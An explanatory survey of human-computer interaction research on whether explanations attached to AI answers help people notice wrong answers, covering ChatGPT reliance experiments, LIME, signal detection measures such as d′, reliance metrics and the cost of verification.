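# Explanation designs that help users detect wrong AI answers

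## Why ordinary explanations make wrong answers persuasive

AI systems that answer questions or recommend decisions often attach an explanation of why the answer is right. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, do this without being asked, following the answer with a paragraph of supporting detail. Some of the answers are wrong, so readers still have to decide whether to accept them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have spent at least a decade testing whether explanations help people notice wrong answers, and the results for ordinary explanations are mostly disappointing.

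For the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. It wrongly answered yes, explaining that humans average 1,000 to 2,000 hairs per square inch and gorillas 3,000 to 4,000, and that the dense hair keeps gorillas warm and protects them from insects. The two species actually have similar hair density, and gorillas look hairier because their hair is coarser and more prominent. Few people know this, and counting hairs is impractical. Because nothing in the explanation looks like a mistake, a reader who knows nothing about hair density has no basis for questioning the figures.

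Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct AI answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls it understudied and potentially just as harmful. The paragraph about gorilla hair is a one-sided explanation, which gives arguments only for the AI's answer.

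### The original hope

The case for explanations rested on the idea that people would recognize bad reasons when they saw them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that lists the input features that counted for and against a single prediction from any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts that a patient has the flu. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and can then decide whether the prediction makes sense.

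The most persuasive example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Seeing those words gives people reason to distrust the classifier despite its high accuracy.

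This worked because the reader knew enough to recognise "Host" as irrelevant, and because LIME derived the list from the classifier's own behaviour, so a bad basis for the prediction appeared in the list. The reader of the gorilla paragraph lacks the relevant knowledge, and the paragraph is a justification of the answer that may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Kim's team got the paragraph by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. When they used the same prompt with the right answer, ChatGPT produced an equally orderly paragraph.

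Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) pointed out in *To Trust or to Think* that most explainable systems depend on users evaluating the content of each explanation. Because this takes effort, they argued, users instead form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that view. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts a similar finding from older psychology work by Langer and colleagues, in which people noticed when an explanation was missing but could be content with one that had no real content. In a trust survey, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding a visual, rule-based or plain-language explanation raised users' ratings of the system's reliability and competence, with no significant difference between the formats. These ratings are only indirect evidence about whether users miss mistakes, since someone can trust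 a system more and still catch its errors.

### The result that changed minds

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured people's actual decisions. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one of those studies, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and people with the AI's help 74.6%, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

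Bansal's team therefore chose questions on which the AI and the average person did about equally well. They tested 1,626 participants on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was RoBERTa, a small language model by present standards. The explanations were highlighted phrases in the reviews and, for the LSAT, short arguments written by a person. None significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. On beer reviews, participants scored 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its prediction.

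The flat average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and the LSAT, less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more in both cases. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could spot most of the AI's errors in that task unaided. Bansal and his co-authors concluded that explanations should inform users instead of merely convincing them.

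### What happens with chatbot answers

Kim and her co-authors studied the question with LLMs in two steps. In June 2024, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT-4o to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. Half of the participants knew little about LLMs and half knew a lot. The questions covered general facts, health or law, and arithmetic. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT offered, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

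ChatGPT's first answer was correct in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and participants agreed with it in 9. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with correct ones. Participants then repeated the tasks using suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they submitted the same answer as before.

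Participants described explanations as a reason to rely on an answer. One judged responses by how well ChatGPT explained them, and said of one they admired, "I would put this on my homework and submit it." Checking sources was the most common way participants caught wrong answers. Across both rounds, they reached the correct answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the result until they found the mistake by looking at the sources. Sixteen people are too few to estimate rates from these results. The researchers used the sessions to choose what to vary in a larger study.

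They preregistered that study, publicly fixing the design and analysis before collecting data, and ran it in August 2024 with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions and, for each, saw one prewritten response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Four of the eight responses were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this or give feedback. Responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. To make sure people needed the response, the team kept only questions that fewer than half of a 50-person pilot group had answered correctly.

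The table gives the share of Theta's answers that participants accepted. The last column is the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Acceptance rate for correct answers | Acceptance rate for wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
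| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations, participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones because the selection favoured questions whose true answers sound unlikely. Comparing rows shows the effect of adding an explanation, which raised the acceptance rate by 11 points for correct answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Explanations therefore reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Measuring whether users also got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones requires both rates, which a discrimination measure such as d′ combines.

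Explanations made wrong answers seem about as well justified as correct ones. On a seven-point scale, adding an explanation raised participants' rating of how well Theta justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was correct and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. Participants also became more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one.

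Unlike explanations, sources alone both raised the acceptance rate for correct answers by about 6 points and lowered the rate for wrong answers by 10. People also spent longer on wrong answers when they had sources, 1.39 minutes compared with 0.89. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, bringing the rate back up to 76.9%.

Whether sources alone are the better choice depends on how often the assistant is right, and Theta was right only half the time. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources plus an explanation only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly 74% of the time if they saw both and 69% if they saw only sources. But with both, they would also accept more of its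 wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered them. People opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and perhaps slightly less often when there was also an explanation (the difference was only marginally significant). Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes against 1.08. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links, though some of that gap may be due to differences between people who click and people who don't. Even after opening a source, people still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases. These conditions were favourable, because the sources were all real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links a chatbot supplies.

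### Do readers notice bad reasoning?

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The content of an explanation therefore matters to some readers, but participants still accepted most wrong answers whose own explanations refuted them. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

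In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a moral scenario with a verdict and a step-by-step explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4V. Some explanations had no errors, while the researchers had altered others by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail or removing a step. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged an error in 15.5% of the error-free explanations. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six models. Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors but hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

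Everyday readers probably notice fewer errors than these detection rates suggest, because the researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, and nobody asks chatbot users that. Trust in the system also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), which suggests that many people judged the reasoning by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

### Newer evidence

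Kim's responses came from a 2024 model, but later experiments broadly support her result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course, with GPT-4o's predictions to help them. People followed a prediction more often when it came with a written explanation, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not measurably change.

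In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested high school graduates on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which participants could follow but mostly not solve. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that produces step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Participants shown only the answer accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, these rates were 74.0% and 58.0%, and with the reasoning trace they were 75.0% and 54.0%. The paper calls both formats persuasive but not informative. The figures support this only weakly, because the trace barely changed acceptance of wrong answers, and with 25 people per condition, the four-point rise from the one-sided explanation amounts to about four judgments.

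In the same experiment, participants said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanation after the fact, so it was less closely connected than the trace to how the answer was actually produced.

One-sided explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this on LSAT questions, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small overall gain in correct decisions. But the benefit is not reliable, and designers have tried three other approaches. The first changes the explanation so that it compares the answer with an alternative or includes the arguments against it. The second makes checking easier, which seems worth trying when opening a source doubles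 the time a question takes and most people never do it. The third makes users think before accepting the answer, for example by asking for their own judgment first.

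## How to tell better error detection from more or less trust

A new explanation design can make users accept fewer wrong answers by making them more suspicious of every answer, or accept more correct answers by making them more trusting in general. Neither change means that users have become better at noticing mistakes. To find out whether they have, researchers need to record whether users accept or reject both correct and wrong answers, which gives four possible outcomes.

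| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct decision |

The acceptance rate for correct answers is the share of them that users accept, so it uses only the top row. The acceptance rate for wrong answers uses only the bottom row. A user who accepts 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones has not told them apart.

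### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, combines the two rates. It assumes that the user forms an impression of how likely each answer is to be right. Correct answers seem more convincing on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some correct ones. The user accepts any answer that seems convincing enough to meet their acceptance threshold. Discrimination depends on how far apart the impressions of correct and wrong answers are. Lowering the threshold makes the user accept more correct answers and more wrong ones.

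Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used this theory to describe how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, with these formulas:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

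c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for correct answers) + z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by only 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10, because it takes a much larger shift in people's impressions to persuade the last few doubters.

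If users' impressions of correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres. A d′ of 0 means that users can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. A negative d′ means that they accept wrong answers more often than correct ones, as participants in the study by Kim and her colleagues did when the fictional assistant gave neither explanations nor sources. The value of c is negative when users accept answers readily and positive when they are reluctant to. Some researchers treat the error as the thing to detect, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. This reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

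Suppose users accept 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a company tries three new designs. These numbers are invented.

| | Acceptance rate for correct answers | Acceptance rate for wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Design A | 85% | 68% | 0.57 | −0.75 |
| Design B | 55% | 35% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Design C | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

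Design A makes users accept more answers and design B makes them accept fewer, but both leave d′ close to 0.5. Only design C makes users better at telling right answers from wrong ones, roughly doubling d′.

### Why accuracy can reward indiscriminate acceptance

Many experiments report how often users make the correct decision, which means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Unlike d′, this depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability p, then:

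accuracy = p × (acceptance rate for correct answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance rate for wrong answers)

The next table applies this to the same designs. It also gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong, another common measure.

| | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 95% of the time | Accepted answers that are wrong, AI right 50% | Accepted answers that are wrong, AI right 95% |
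|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0% | 69.0% | 41.7% | 3.6% |
| Design A | 58.5% | 82.4% | 44.4% | 4.0% |
| Design B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| Design C | 70.0% | 74.5% | 31.8% | 2.4% |

Of the three designs, Design A gives users the lowest accuracy when the AI is right half the time and the highest when it is right 95% of the time, even though they behave the same way in both cases. In the second case, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95%.

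Design A may still be a good choice for a very accurate AI. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, users of design A would accept 34 wrong answers and reject about 143 correct ones, while users of design C would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject about 238 correct ones. Design C is better only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about six times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which seems plausible for a medical diagnosis but much less so for a film recommendation.

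But design C's disadvantage comes entirely from its users' threshold for accepting answers. If they accepted answers as readily as design A's users do (c = −0.75), they would accept about 90% of correct answers and 59% of wrong ones, beating design A's users on both. Better discrimination improves the trade-off between accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, and users can then set their threshold to suit the stakes.

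The best threshold depends on the AI's accuracy and the harm each type of error does. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a neutral threshold (c = 0) is best only if accepting a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Sometimes people should accept more of the AI's answers. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people alone, Berger and colleagues calculated that participants would have gained a lot by following the AI more often.

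### Problems with other measures

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, and found that researchers had not agreed on how to measure this. By their count, an intervention helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Because the studies used different measures, we cannot infer from these counts how often people got better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones.

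The simplest measure is how often users agree with the AI, but users with the same agreement rate can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if an AI is right on two thirds of two-choice questions and users agree with it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. It is 100% if they accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, and 33.3% if they accept every wrong answer and reject half of the right ones.

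Self-reported trust has a similar problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), while those who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a rating that included questions about trust rose with both accuracy (0.26) and overreliance (0.22). A design that raised such a rating might have helped users, misled them, or done both.

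If a study measures only overreliance, a design can score well just by making users more suspicious of all answers. Designs B and C both cut acceptance of wrong answers to 35%, so they look equally good on that measure, but design B's users also reject almost half of the correct answers. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts people as skilled only if they both catch errors and leave correct statements alone.

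Palod and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust". This measure helps someone judge how far to believe the answers they have already accepted, but it can fall while overreliance rises. In their experiment with exam problems, one-sided explanations led participants to accept more of the wrong answers, yet false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of correct answers rose even more. False trust also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, as design A's drop from 44.4% to 4.0% shows. Palod's team also point out that users could minimise it by rejecting every answer.

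Combined scores can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, and the researchers caution against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

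### Measures that use the person's first answer

Someone who accepts a correct answer may have known it already. To separate the AI's influence from prior knowledge, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. They counted only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right:

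- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI wrong.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. They are closely related to the two acceptance rates, since RAIR is how often people switch to correct advice and 100% minus RSR is how often they switch to wrong advice. A lower threshold for switching therefore raises RAIR and reduces RSR.

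Schemmer's team tested the measures with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. For some participants, the system also used LIME to highlight the words that had influenced its prediction. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but this difference was not significant.

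Without highlighting, participants switched to correct advice in 29.6% of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%, so they barely distinguished between the two (d′ was about 0.04). The paper interprets the RSR of 71.9%, the share of cases in which they didn't switch to wrong advice, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflects their reluctance to change their minds.

With highlighting, d′ was about 0.23. Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than increase acceptance, because RSR would have fallen significantly if that were all they did. The lack of a significant fall is weak evidence, since a study can easily miss a modest one. The changes in accuracy support their argument better. People's final answers were 2.5 points more accurate than their first ones with highlighting and 1.6 points less accurate without it, a significant difference. However,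 final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer case of a shift in users' threshold for accepting AI answers. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance (RAIR, how often users switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one) than explanations that only listed important features. They also produced lower relative self-reliance (RSR, how often users keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong) than no explanation at all.

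*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance from these measures when the person's first answer already matches the AI's. Leaving those cases out can discard most of the data. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people and AI disagreed only about a third of the time. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a clearly positive c. Explanations did not consistently change d′ or c. These people were more reluctant to adopt the AI's answer than the chatbot users in Kim's study, perhaps because they were judging things like reviews and skin lesions, on which they could form their own opinion. Chatbot users often ask a question because they have no answer of their own, and requiring them to give one first may itself change how they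 respond.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each accepted answer was right. If an AI is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question and the user 60% of the time, following the AI is sensible even though the AI will sometimes be wrong. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with that of a rational decision-maker who knows how likely each is to be right. They separately calculate the person's loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong questions.

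Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 40 two-choice questions, of which the AI has 25 right and the user 15. A perfect judge would follow the AI on exactly those 25 and get all 40 right. The user follows it on 30, so even with the best possible choice of 30 questions, they would get only 35 right. The five answers lost by relying too much are the reliance loss. In fact, the user follows the AI on 20 questions where it is right and 10 where it is wrong, and gets 25 right, the same as if they had always followed it. The difference between 35 and 25 is the discrimination loss, which at 10 answers is twice the reliance loss.

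Guo and colleagues applied their method to the LSAT questions from the experiment by Bansal's team. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal's team had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions (the discrimination loss), so persuading participants to trust it less would have achieved little. No type of explanation significantly reduced either kind of loss. The main estimate assumes a rational decision-maker who knows perfectly which side is right, so the discrimination loss includes errors that no real person could have detected. Guo's team reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

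Their method measures losses in terms of what matters in the task, which d′ cannot do. But it needs each person's own answer and enough data to estimate how a rational decision-maker would act. Calculating d′ needs only the two acceptance rates, so d′ is easier to compare across published experiments.

### What d′ assumes

The main assumption behind d′ is that users' impressions of correct answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a change in users' threshold for accepting an answer can change d′ even though their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones stays the same.

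*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports an experiment in which d′, a measure of detection ability, fell when professional airport screeners became more cautious, although their ability had probably not changed. For half of the images, the screeners were told to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who became more cautious, detection of familiar prohibited items rose from 79% to 90%, and false alarms on harmless bags rose from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones. Yet they took longer over each image, and eye tracking gave no sign that they were searching less well.

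A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which makes impressions of dangerous bags more varied than impressions of harmless ones. Wrong AI answers may vary in the same way. Some come with figures that contradict them, while others are as plausible as the claim about gorilla hair. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for unequal variation:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(acceptance rate for correct answers) − s × z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

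Here s is the spread of impressions of wrong answers divided by the spread for correct ones. If s is 1.67, about as unequal as in the baggage studies, d_a is 0.38 for the invented baseline, 0.19 for design A, 0.56 for design B and 0.96 for design C. Design A now seems to harm discrimination and design B to improve it, although d′ was almost the same for both. Design C is still the best, and its users accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than at baseline, which is an improvement whatever the shape of the curves. When both acceptance rates move in the same direction, a small change in d′ deserves much less confidence.

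Calculating d′ from published averages also tends to understate how well individuals discriminate. For example, a suspicious user who accepts 40% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.5, as does a trusting user who accepts 96% and 60%. Their average rates are 68% and 32%, which give a d′ of only 0.94. A design could therefore raise the d′ calculated from averages just by making people's thresholds more alike.

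Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but is difficult when each person sees only a few answers. Someone who accepts all four wrong answers has an acceptance rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half an answer to the number accepted and one to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few answers, the correction greatly affects the result.

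d′ depends on the questions. An experiment full of obvious mistakes will produce a higher d′ than one full of subtle ones, so the fairest comparisons are between designs tested on the same questions. d′ also doesn't measure how much time users spend catching each error.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 46.9% when they also saw arguments for and against it. Each figure comes from about 25 people judging four wrong answers each, or roughly 100 judgments. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage would typically vary by chance from one such sample to another, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For each of these figures it is about 5 percentage points, and for the difference between them it is:

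√(0.542 × 0.458 / 100 + 0.469 × 0.531 / 100) ≈ 0.071

The difference is 7.3 points, with a standard error of 7.1. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from a 21-point reduction in overreliance to a 7-point increase. The two-sided explanation may well have reduced overreliance, but these numbers alone are not enough to establish that.

To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant seven-point difference, a study would need about 800 judgments of wrong answers per design, or 200 people judging four each. In practice it would need more than this, because the estimate treats every judgment as independent, and four judgments from one trusting person provide less information than four from different people.

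Differences in d′ are also hard to establish because each one combines the uncertainty of four percentages. With 100 judgments behind each percentage, the difference in d′ between the invented baseline and design C would be 0.54, with a standard error of 0.26, so the experiment would only just detect a doubling of d′.

Larger gaps can also be inconclusive. In a test with visual pattern puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* measured how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. They did so 16.2% of the time with a written explanation and 37.5% of the time when they saw the probability the AI gave to each option. Each condition had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. The paper's test across all four conditions found no significant difference (p = 0.055). Treating the 80 judgments in each condition as independent would make the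 gap between these two designs about three standard errors wide, which would normally count as strong evidence. An experiment this small can easily miss a real benefit, so the result does not mean that the designs work equally well.

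## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Opening a source roughly doubled the time people in Kim's experiment spent on a question, and most of them never opened one. Verification cost is the time and mental effort a user needs to check whether an answer is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this cost, often unconsciously, against what they gain from being right. They can solve the task themselves, use the AI's explanation to check its answer, or accept the answer without checking it. If this is correct, overreliance is partly a strategic choice, and an explanation reduces it only by making checking much easier.

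Vasconcelos's team describe this trade-off in words. As a simple inequality, checking is worthwhile when:

chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking catches the error × loss avoided > effort of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes. These numbers and the others in this table are invented.

| | Effort | Chance of catching an error | Expected saving | Net benefit |
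|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer unread | 0 min | 0% | 0 min | 0 min |
| Check an easy explanation | 3 min | 80% | 4.8 min | +1.8 min |
| Check a difficult explanation | 8 min | 80% | 4.8 min | −3.2 min |
| Solve a hard task alone | 10 min | 90% | 5.4 min | −4.6 min |
| Solve an easy task alone | 1 min | 90% | 5.4 min | +4.4 min |

If a task is hard and there is no explanation, the user's best option is to accept the answer without checking it. Checking becomes the better option only with an explanation that is easy to use. If the task is easy, an explanation makes no difference because the user would solve the task anyway. Vasconcelos and her co-authors think many earlier experiments found no benefit because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients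 if they must also estimate the calories in each one.

Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If only 5% of answers are wrong, checking with the easy explanation saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the three minutes the check takes. But if a wrong answer wastes ten hours, the same check saves 24 minutes on average.

The inequality leaves out the risk that checking leads the user to reject a correct answer. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and checking leads the user to reject half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. The user would avoid accepting 25 wrong answers but would reject about 48 correct ones. Even if it took no time, this check would be worth doing only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

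### When overreliance is rational

Even someone who knows exactly how accurate they and the AI are may have good reason to follow the less accurate of the two. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this by comparing the expected value of accepting the AI's advice with that of solving the task alone. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one incurs a penalty β, and solving the task costs effort λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the two values are:

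accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solving: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

A person who is right 90% of the time should sometimes follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, because solving the problem themselves takes effort. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and the person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving, they should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 73% of the time.

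The calculation counts only the user's own rewards and penalties. A busy doctor can save effort by not checking a diagnosis, but the patient bears most of the harm if it is wrong, so skipping the check can still be a bad choice overall.

Holstein's team tried to change the balance with bonuses in an experiment where 180 people classified distorted images with an AI's help. Some earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Others earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. This flat bonus encouraged people to solve images themselves at the expense of accuracy. A third group could earn a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. This bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved final decisions.

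### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was generally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The main type of explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

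In the first study, 340 people solved easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50) mazes. Without highlighting, they accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but made no clear difference in the others. The researchers had predicted the results for the easy and hard mazes but had expected highlighting to help in the medium ones too.

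For hard mazes, the paper reports an effect of 1.74 on its statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a difference in log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without highlighting. We can't calculate d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the paper doesn't give the acceptance rate for correct answers. But highlighting seems to have improved this ability, because it also raised accuracy in the hard mazes. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accuracy would probably have fallen if highlighting had only made people more suspicious of every answer.

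Another 170 people received the AI's route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. In medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw highlighting. They did no better than people who had no explanation. The most likely reason is the extra effort of following the directions, since they described the same kind of route as the highlighting.

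An exploratory study made the errors in hard mazes even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only three, for a total of 45 judgments. A true acceptance rate of 5% would produce the same result about one time in ten. Participants also didn't have to check the route themselves, because the blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong. A system that could detect its own illegal moves could withhold the answer instead.

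The researchers paid 114 people 1 cent per correct answer for half the session and 50 cents for the other half. People accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Highlighting had a larger effect than the increase in pay (2.47 compared with 0.93 on the model's scale).

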